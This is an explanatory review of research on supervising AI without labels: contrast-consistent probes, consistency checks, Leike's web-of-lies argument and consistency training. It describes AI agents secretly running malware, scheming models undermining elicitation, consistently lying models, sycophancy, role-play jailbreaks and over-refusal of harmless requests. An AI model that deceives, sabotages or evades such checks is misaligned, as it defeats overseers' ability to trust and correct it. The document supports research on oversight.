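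The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, which Kordi and colleagues found to be poor predictors of what is hard for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics dataset and at −0.08 on another. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include some that are hard for models, which would make transfer to human-hard questions look strong. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, so training on easy examples had less ability left to bring out.

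Difficulty for humans is the natural measure for oversight, because people's ability determines which questions get labels. But the questions that matter most may also be at the limit of a superhuman model's ability, which would make them hard for both people and the model. In that case, Kordi and colleagues' results are the more relevant warning.

### Why the two seem to fit together

A label-free method learns from unlabelled examples of the hard task developers care about, but it may pick out the wrong concept. Labels on easy examples identify the concept, but those examples may look quite different from the hard task.

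Suppose the hard task is to tell accurate political statements from inaccurate ones, and the easy labels are for statements about which of two numbers is larger. In this invented example, three features compete:

| Feature | Splits the political statements cleanly? | Agrees with the easy labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing or right-wing | Yes | No, number comparisons have no politics |
| Larger number comes first | No, few statements compare numbers | Yes |
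| True or false | Yes | Yes |

Only truth satisfies both tests. A method that uses both kinds of data could in principle find it where either kind alone would not.

Canavan and colleagues tested this idea in February 2026, along with the label-free and easy-to-hard methods it builds on. Their hybrid trains one probe with a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard, unlabelled}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{labels}}(\text{easy})$$

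The first term is the loss from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The second penalizes wrong answers on the easy questions, and *λ* sets its weight.

They also hoped ensembling would help. Even if truth is not the most prominent feature in the data, it may be among the first hundred or so, and a weighted vote might recover it. They built ensembles from 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading directions from principal component analysis (PCA). One rule for weighting the votes uses no labels. It adds the probes one by one and reverses any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on half or more of the examples.

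The other rule weights each probe according to its AUROC on the easy examples, so it combines easy-to-hard generalization with label-free supervision. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with a higher AUROC get much more weight, but weak probes still count. If one probe out of 128 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good one gets about 30% of the total weight. The other 127 share the rest, though their errors may partly cancel.

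### The stress test

Benchmarks usually have equal numbers of true and false statements, no feature more salient than truth, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each break one of these conditions. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Challenge | Data | What was different | Model |
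|---|---|---|---|
| A feature more salient than truth | School mathematics (GSM8K), one right and one wrong solution per question | A professor's opinion, odd punctuation or a change of tense favoured or marked one solution at random | 8B |
| A feature more salient than truth | Statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (LIAR) | Each had an accuracy label and an unrelated political label | 8B |
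| A feature more salient than truth | Comments from a news site (Civil Comments) | Some were toxic, some sexually explicit | 8B |
| Unbalanced training set | GSM8K solutions | Between 0% and 100% were correct | 8B |
| Unbalanced training set | Sequences of computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | 50%, 99% or 100% were safe | 8B and 70B |
| Questions with no answer to know | GSM8K solutions mixed with political value claims | The value claims are neither true nor false | 70B |

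They compared prompting with and without examples, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA, a probe trained on the number comparisons, and the new combinations. The ceilings were the same kinds of prompts and probes with correct labels. They left out ICM because bootstrapping had matched its accuracy with much less compute.

### Politics instead of accuracy

Of the changes made to the mathematics problems, the one that reduced accuracy most was adding a statement that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. With altered punctuation most lost less than 5 points, and with altered tense less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person stands out more to the model than grammar does. If so, the feature these methods are most likely to find instead of truth is also the one ARC worried about,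 because it reflects what somebody believes.

On the PolitiFact statements, only the prompt indicated what the researchers wanted. Every method's answers agreed more with the political labels than with the accuracy labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. Every method except the PCA ensembles still agreed more with the political labels when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

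The CCS loss shows how this can happen. A probe for left-wing politics might give a statement a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05, because the model separates left from right sharply. A probe for accuracy might give 0.7 and 0.3, because the model separates true from false less sharply. Both pairs add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero for both probes. The confidence term is the square of the smaller number, which is 0.0025 for the politics probe and 0.09 for the accuracy probe. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the politics probe, even if the model can distinguish true statements from false ones fairly well.

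Adding the easy labels did not fix this. One likely reason is that a probe can satisfy both losses without finding truth. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so they don't penalize a probe for using politics. A probe can add a direction that responds to numbers to one that responds to politics and do well on both sets. The argument for combining the methods assumes that a probe must choose a single feature.

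The PCA ensembles' success did not carry over to the news comments, where the prompt asked for either toxic or sexually explicit comments. Toxicity was more salient, and when the prompt asked for explicitness, nearly every method tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, though it had followed politics on the PolitiFact statements. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalization, a technique designed to remove distracting features, on the problems with the professor's opinion, but it made no appreciable difference.

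### Malicious commands among safe ones

The Ctrl-Z data come from research on supervising AI agents. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, carried out system administration tasks in ten steps, either honestly or while trying to download and run dummy malware. Filtering left 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks. The researchers included a training set with no malicious sequences because a developer looking for sabotage might have no examples of it.

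When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe isn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance cannot affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method scored only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with that model when the training set was balanced.

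Imbalance does damage partly because the normalization step in CCS and PCA probes subtracts much of the truth signal when most questions have the same answer. Suppose true texts score +1 along some truth direction and false ones −1. If nearly all sequences are safe, "No" is almost always the true answer to "Is this sequence suspicious?", so the "No" texts average close to +1, and subtracting that average leaves the true ones near 0.

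| Share of safe sequences | Average score of "No" texts | Safe, after subtraction | Malicious, after subtraction | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the balanced set, another feature needs a variance above 1 to displace truth in PCA, but in a set that is 99% safe it needs only 0.04. In a blog post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name answer length as one such feature in the command data and blame it for poor results even in the balanced set.

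But developers could not have used the theory to predict which kind of imbalance would hurt. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, and clearly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues found the first result surprising, because the subtraction should remove the truth signal equally whether the solutions are all wrong or all right.

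Even 0.87 would be a modest result for finding rare sabotage. A detector of that quality might catch 80% of malicious sequences while wrongly flagging 20% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were malicious, it would flag 80 of them along with 1,980 safe ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

The dataset has a flaw that could inflate the methods' scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could score well partly by detecting who wrote the commands.

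One possible remedy is to label the training set roughly, for example by asking the model directly, and then resample it until the two groups are about equal. Canavan and colleagues mention this but did not test it. They point out that the rough labels could be wrong for the other two reasons, because they track a salient feature or are overconfident.

### Value claims scored like arithmetic

Some questions have no answer that the model could know. To represent these, Canavan and colleagues used political claims, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic part of personal liberty, and mixed them with mathematics solutions. A good method would score right solutions very high, wrong ones very low, and the political claims in between.

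They measured this with what they call relative confidence. If *G* is the set of scores on mathematics, *P* the set on politics, and *μ* the average of each, then

$$\text{Relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The figure is near 100% when the mathematics scores are spread widely and the political scores cluster in the middle. Invented scores illustrate the other possibilities.

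| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence | What the method did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at +4, half at −4 | Half at +0.5, half at −0.5 | 98% | Stayed unsure about politics |
| Half at +4, half at −4 | Half at +4, half at −4 | 50% | Judged politics as firmly as arithmetic |
| Half at +6, half at +4 | Half at −4, half at −6 | 2% | Sorted by subject |

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, this means the political scores spread at least four-fifths as widely as the mathematical ones. A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did well, so the model's hidden states contain a distinction between the two kinds of claim that the other methods failed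 to use.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated mathematics from politics, as in the last row of the table. An ensemble weighted by the easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions less well. Bootstrapped prompting ranked them well but ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Because each round builds on the previous round's guesses, a slight initial bias can grow into a consistent one. No round includes an example marked as undecided.

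CCS discourages uncertainty more directly. A claim with no answer should get a probability of 0.5, and so should its negation. These probabilities are consistent, but the confidence term gives them the highest loss of any consistent pair, so CCS penalizes a probe for answering 0.5 even when that is right.

The unnatural mixture of mathematics solutions and political claims probably made the problem worse. The two look very different, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this helped some methods sort by subject. Hard research questions would probably look more like the answerable ones around them. That would remove an easy wrong way to split the data, but it might also make the unanswerable questions harder to detect.

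### Where the hopes helped

| Test | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of political statements | PCA ensembles | All other methods, including CCS with easy labels added |
| Sexually explicit comments | Bootstrapped prompting | All other methods, including the ensembles |
| Malicious commands, 99% or 100% safe training data | Probe trained on easy labels, with the larger model | The same probe with the smaller model, and everything that learned from the command data |
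| Political value claims | Nothing | All methods |

No method appears in the middle column twice. Ensembling appears there once, and training on a weighted sum of the consistency loss and the easy labels doesn't appear at all. On the command data, adding a label-free signal to the easy labels worked worse than using the easy labels alone, because the signal came from the unbalanced set.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that the two hopes sometimes beat the older methods but that no technique is reliable on all three challenges. The middle column also overstates what developers could achieve, since choosing the right method for each test required seeing the results. Without the answers, a developer would have had no reason to prefer a PCA ensemble over bootstrapping for the political statements, or the reverse for the news comments.

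### Silent failure

A silent failure is one that nobody notices because there are no correct answers to compare with. Label-free methods are especially prone to it because developers most want them for tasks without such answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that an inadequate method may go unnoticed there until it "fails catastrophically".

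With the political statements, a team without accuracy labels might get little warning that it had found the wrong probe. The probe would have a low loss, give opposite answers to opposite claims and split the data cleanly. In the worked example above, the politics probe's loss is 36 times lower than the accuracy probe's, so a team that compared several runs by their loss would be more likely to choose the politics probe.

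Reading through the results helps only if people can recognize the errors. Anyone can notice that a supposed fact-checker always sides with one party. But if the salient feature were a mistaken belief that the readers share, the errors would look correct to them.

Researchers also rely on labels in less obvious ways. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose each label-free probe's direction, and they read the hidden states from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K. Sun and colleagues needed answers to decide when to stop training. A developer without answers has to guess each of these settings, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed, just as a wrong concept can. The methods Canavan and colleagues tested had the right settings and still failed, which, if anything, makes the results look worse for the methods.

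They recommend testing on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of real uses, instead of on GSM8K or standard preference datasets. They add that a method that passes their tests could still run into a problem nobody had thought of.

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, is more hopeful. In a comment on a separate forum discussion, he writes that unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". He questions why methods developed on one series of tasks should fail on held-out tasks. He also notes that people can find a workaround that gives an objective answer for some superhuman tasks.

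An objective check on even a few superhuman tasks would expose some silent failures. It is reasonable to expect generalization between similar sets of tasks, but in the tests above, changing one property of the data at a time was enough to reorder the methods. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can build test tasks that resemble the real ones closely enough, and neither side has evidence from a superhuman task.

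In a discussion under the earlier post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a reader raised a related worry that developers would adopt the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark, for instance by adding a few thousand training examples targeting the weakness it measures. A reply, evidently from the team, said a technique would be worth using if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including ones other people had built, without exploiting some difference between the tests and reality. It also said that training only on easy data works poorly when the hard data are different enough.

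### What the tests leave out

The experiments are narrower than the conclusion might suggest. They cover prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, which produced some of the best earlier results for label-free methods. They also leave out weak-to-strong training. Canavan and colleagues think its confidence losses resemble the unsupervised methods they tested, but weak labels might have steered a probe away from politics, and these experiments don't show whether they would have.

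The test of easy-to-hard generalization was also severe. Hase and colleagues usually trained on easier questions from the same subject, while Canavan and colleagues trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on malware and political facts. Canavan and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary experiments that added more sets of simple statements. But a developer who wanted to catch subtle sabotage could label obvious cases of sabotage, and would surely do so before labelling number comparisons. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence about generalization between distant subjects than about training on the best easy data people could collect.

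Larger models may also behave differently. The number-comparison probe's AUROC on the command data was 0.20 higher with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the 8-billion-parameter one. This is a single result on one dataset, and both models are small by 2026 standards, but it fits the idea that truth becomes a more general feature as models grow. A model that could reason before answering might also separate facts from politics more sharply.

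These tests used simple consistency properties, chiefly the negation rule. Canavan and colleagues express hope for more sophisticated properties but did not study them. Political leaning easily passes the negation test, but it might fail a test based on implications between statements about the same event, because both political sides make true statements, and those statements must be consistent with each other.

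They did not study scheming models either. In every dataset, the misleading feature was there by accident or because the researchers had added it at random. A scheming model might deliberately interfere with the elicitation, and it need not choose its false answers at random.

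## What can consistency checks show when nobody can grade the answers?

Evaluators can also test a finished model for consistency, no matter how its developers trained it. If its answers contradict each other, evaluators know that at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answers.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a general framework for running such tests on models that outperform people. A check needs two relations that people can verify. If the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ stand in relation $P$, then the true answers must stand in relation $Q$, so a consistent model $f$ satisfies

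$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

A team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, but a consistency check can't show which. The check would also miss both errors if the model gave a team with almost no hope a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of surviving the group stage.

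Software testers have used this approach, called metamorphic testing, since the 1990s. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes the relation being checked as a necessary condition of correctness. Every correct program satisfies it, so a violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right output. Some incorrect programs satisfy it too, so passing the check proves much less than failing it.

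### Errors found without an answer key

Chess engines play far better than people, but the rules of chess still provide simple checks on them. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If there are no pawns on the board and castling is not possible, rotating the board does not affect the game, so the rating should not change. The estimated outcome should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move.

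The engine passed these checks most of the time. Its ratings of rotated or mirrored boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). One violation exposed a blunder in a position from a master-level game. The recommended move let White force checkmate, and Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after it.

Fluri and colleagues made the chess engine stronger by letting it search eight times as many positions before each rating, and the number of consistency violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to maximize inconsistency found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling. Finding no violations in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has none.

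Language models were much less consistent when asked for forecasts. The table gives the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move only in the possible direction over the years, as with sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
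| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is not comparable with the others because its measure is the square root of a difference, so a mismatch of 0.04 is enough to exceed the threshold. Even so, GPT-4's small improvement on Bayes' rule suggests that checking more complicated relations continues to reveal errors after a model has mastered simple ones.

A contradiction proves an error only if the relation being tested holds and the evaluator has read the answers correctly. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reviewers examined 967 apparent violations and judged about 62% to be real faults. Some false alarms came from questions with several right answers. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that calls him the singer in one answer and the author in another has made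 no mistake. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, though the unlabelled tests caught some that the labelled tests missed.

*LGMT* (2026) describes a way to reduce these false alarms by building the related questions from formal logic. Testers still have to rule out errors in translating the logic into language and in parsing the model's reply before they count a violation as a potential inconsistency.

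### How much a passed check is worth

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass should raise confidence in a claim. In this invented example, a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true before the check. True claims pass 95% of the time and false ones 40%. True claims sometimes fail because the model gets the related question wrong. After one pass, the chance that the claim is true is

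$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.665}{0.785} \approx 0.85$$

If the claim passes a second, independent check with the same error rates, the chance rises to about 0.93. If it instead fails the first check, the chance drops to about 0.16, so a failure changes the evaluator's opinion much more than a pass does.

Passing a second consistency check is weaker evidence that a claim is true if the same false claims tend to pass both checks. If the second check merely repeats the first, it adds nothing. Even if the checks differ, the model may hold a coherent false belief, answering every related question as though the falsehood were true, and such a belief passes as often as the truth does.

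| What the false claims are like | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| They pass each check independently, 40% of the time | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| They pass the second check whenever they passed the first, as true claims do | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A third are coherent false beliefs that pass 95% of the time; the rest pass 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| All are coherent false beliefs that pass 95% of the time | 0.70 | 0.70 |

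The third row is the one to worry about in practice. False claims pass each check 40% of the time on average, so measuring each check separately would give the same error rates as in the first row. But the second check mostly catches errors that the first was already likely to catch. However many more checks of this kind a claim passed, confidence in it could not rise above 0.875, because seven true claims would remain for every coherent false one.

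Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question many times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models the same trivia and science questions repeatedly and called an error self-consistent if 16 answers all meant the same wrong thing. They compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more.

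A detector that measures disagreement among a model's answers separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, at best about as good as guessing. The low score is partly a result of how Tan and colleagues selected those errors, since they chose ones where the answers agreed. Asking related questions is also a stronger test than repeating the same one, and might have caught some of these errors.

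Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested directly whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They used questions about events that had already happened but fell after the models' training data ended. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If a model gives an event the probability $p$ and its negation $q$, the violation is

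$$V = -2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\Big)$$

The value is zero when the two forecasts, $p$ and $q$, add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both totals are off by 0.1. An error of that size matters more near 0 or 1, where it can turn a remote possibility into a substantial one.

Paleka and colleagues then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The correlation was highest, up to 0.92, for the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. The negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on questions from prediction markets but −0.36 on questions written from news articles,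 where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

That is discouraging for label-free training, because Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) relies on the negation rule. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies that rule, which is why CCS also needs a confidence term. The same model passes the rewording check but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. So these scores may help rank forecasters on questions about 2028, for which the team built 3,000 checks, but they cannot show that any particular forecast is right.

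### The web of lies

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), Jan Leike proposes combining many such checks. He wants models to tell the truth even when people cannot verify it, and he reasons that lying is harder for a model when there are more ways to catch it. He describes many alignment techniques as consistency checks. The last column of the table is an assessment of where each check gets evidence beyond the model's own answers.

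| Technique | What has to agree | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | The model's work on a whole task and on the parts done separately | None, if the same model does both |
| Critique | The model's behaviour and its own explanations or criticisms | None |
| Cross-examination | Answers to the same question asked in different ways | None |
| Logic and probability | Statements about related claims | The rules that people and the model accept |
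| Weak-to-strong generalization | The model's claims and those of a copy trained on human labels | The human labels |
| Interpretability | The model's claims and what researchers understand of its internals | The internal activity |

A model that passes every consistency check either tells the truth or is, in Leike's phrase, an "incredibly consistent liar". Each added check raises the minimum capability a model needs to lie consistently, so developers would need enough checks to push that minimum above the capability of their best model. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answers or any single check to be reliable.

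The argument depends on each additional check making it harder to lie. Checks that only compare a model's answers with one another may not do this, because a single consistent false story could pass critique, cross-examination and logic checks. Cross-examination is also weaker if the model can carry information from one question to the next. Interpretability should add more, since it uses evidence other than what the model says.

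Another model can serve as a more independent check. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Combining a probe trained on the first model's internal activity with one trained on a second model's improved detection of these errors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Training the probes requires labels, so this method would not work where nobody knows any answers.

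Other results suggest that different models share many mistakes:

- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the errors of more capable models are more alike, even after correcting for their higher accuracy.
- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap was larger between accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture.
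- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters put the typical figure between 0.1 and 0.3, though on different questions.
- On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

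The 87% and the 9.6% measure different things. The legal figure covers only questions that models got wrong, and multiple choice leaves few ways to be wrong. The figure from Tan and colleagues also counts questions on which the second model made no consistent error. But given these studies, it is unsafe to multiply the pass rates of several models as though the models were independent, and the problem may grow as models improve.

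Peer prediction uses agreement between models without assuming that the majority is right. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) had several models answer a question and scored each answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict the others' answers. The score is the logarithm of the probability the expert gives another model's answer after seeing the scored answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave before. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.47. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, since it doesn't have to judge which answer is correct.

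In their experiments, the method resisted deception better as the size difference between expert and models grew, and it still worked when the models were over 100 times larger. A conventional AI judge did worse than guessing when it faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. However, the method's guarantee covers only honesty. If all the models and experts start from the same background beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Models trained on similar data may come closer to meeting that condition, but they may also honestly report the same mistake, and each wrong answer would then help to predict the others.

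Leike's argument also assumes that developers can compare their model's capability with the capability needed to lie consistently, but nobody currently measures either one well. He calls pretraining compute "a pretty imperfect proxy" for capability. He also points out that models have different strengths from people. His example is GPT-4, which would beat anyone at trivia quizzes but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model could likewise be mediocre on general benchmarks but very good at keeping a false story consistent. The chess results suggest that stronger models would also require more checks, because the stronger engine contradicted itself less often.

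The web-of-lies argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Maintaining a lie takes effort because the model has to keep track of both what it believes and what it has claimed. A model that sincerely holds a coherent false belief has nothing extra to track, and it can pass every check that relies on its own answers.

### Testing with a check or training on it

Developers who find contradictions will want to train them away, which can make the check less informative. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, uses an example to show the size of the effect. Suppose 10 in every 100 trained models are aligned, and an alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers test finished models and discard those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

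If developers instead train each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, training would probably teach misaligned models to pass without making them aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned would then stay near 10%. Keeping the test out of training requires more training runs, because only 18 of the 100 models pass, so developers would need between five and six runs on average to get one that does. It also helps little if aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

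*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that holding a test back is not always the better choice. Write $A$ for an aligned model and $T$ for a passed test. For any way of training,

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, which measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. It may raise the second factor, the odds that training produced an aligned model. In the example, holding the test back gives 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. If training on the test made it useless, the first factor would be 1. Training on it would still give better odds than holding it back if more than half of the resulting models were aligned.

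The same trade-off applies to single claims. In the earlier calculation, one pass raised confidence from 0.7 to 0.85. If developers train the model until false claims pass as often as true ones, a pass no longer raises confidence. Training would then have to raise the model's accuracy above 85% to give the evaluator more confidence than a pass on a check held back from training, although more than a fifth of claims don't pass the held-back check.

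Some evidence bears on whether making a model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, as a simple stand-in for training. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

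Paleka and colleagues also tested a program that asks GPT-4o mini a set of related questions and adjusts its forecasts towards the nearest consistent set. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the negation and rewording rules. It did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on the other rules. They tried only a few versions, but this is the unfavourable case in the formula above, where the check becomes less informative and the model does not improve.

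The lack of improvement on other rules suggests that training on some checks need not spoil the rest as tests, so developers could train on a few and keep the others for testing. This is close to the main use Paul Christiano sees for unsupervised methods. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency measure without becoming more accurate. They suggest sampling checks at random during training, or having an adversary look for the ones the model is likely to fail.

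### Training for consistency when the right behaviour is known

Training for consistency is less risky when consistency is itself the behaviour developers want. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), addresses two failures where this is true. A sycophantic model changes a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. A jailbroken model refuses a harmful request when asked directly but complies when the request is disguised, for example as role-play. In both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt, and the extra text should not change its response.

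Their methods train the model to treat the altered prompt as it treats the plain one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers introduced, records the model's answer to the plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT), which is new, uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Over the closing text that both prompts share, it penalizes the squared difference between the model's activity on the altered prompt and the original model's activity on the plain one.

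Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. BCT worked much better than the other method against jailbreaks, cutting the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark. The next table shows this model's average results on two benchmarks of attacks and on two of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
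|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT made the model refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of such requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not test it. The evaluation used fewer than 200 harmless requests, deliberately chosen as hard cases, so the table doesn't show how often the model would refuse ordinary users.

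The training needs no written answers, because the model supplies its own targets. This avoids a problem with fixed datasets, which may contain answers from weaker models or follow rules that the developer has since changed. The benefit was clear for sycophancy, where the fixed dataset came from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but less consistent for jailbreaks.

People still need to know what good behaviour is when they choose the plain prompts and the ways of altering them. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues also kept only the requests that the model refused when they were plain and answered when they were disguised. They warn that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

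On factual questions, the method can likewise make a model more committed to a wrong answer, because its answer to the plain question becomes the target. That is acceptable if the aim is only to stop users' opinions from swaying the model. But if the task is to produce a research plan that nobody can evaluate, developers would not know which of the model's plain answers were good enough to use as targets.

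## What part does it play in plans to automate alignment research?

Several alignment teams intend to have AI systems write research plans, so it matters if nobody can evaluate those plans. Their strategy is to align a system just capable enough to do alignment research, then have it work on aligning stronger ones. OpenAI announced this as its Superalignment plan in 2023, and Anthropic tested parts of the idea in April and August 2026. The AI systems doing this research may use label-free supervision in the training methods they invent, and developers may need it to train those systems on work that people cannot grade.

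### Aligning a system that can do the rest

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike targets models less than four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute beyond human level, and he puts superintelligence more than ten orders beyond. People would have to develop the techniques for the first four orders themselves, and AI systems doing alignment research would work out the rest.

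Leike relies partly on people being better at judging work than at producing it. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its contractors' ability to evaluate answers was about two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute ahead of their ability to write them. But Leike says four orders might be too few because models have uneven skills. A model that beats human researchers at every part of alignment research will probably be far ahead of them at many other things, and may be well past the target.

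In his 2023 conversation with Filan, Leike describes a gradual handover in which people pass on one type of task at a time and concentrate on what remains. To increase output greatly, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If all tasks took equal time, people who still did 1% of them could finish a hundred projects in the time one takes today. The first automated researchers would work out how to align their own successors rather than superintelligence, and those successors would do the same for the next generation.

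Leike argued that a system that automates alignment research needs no long-term goals, because it can do small jobs such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that the prompt can include the wider aims, and that a person can judge whether a suggestion looks better than their own ideas without waiting years to see how it turns out. This approach relies heavily on human ratings of research directions, which become less reliable as the suggestions go beyond what the raters can understand.

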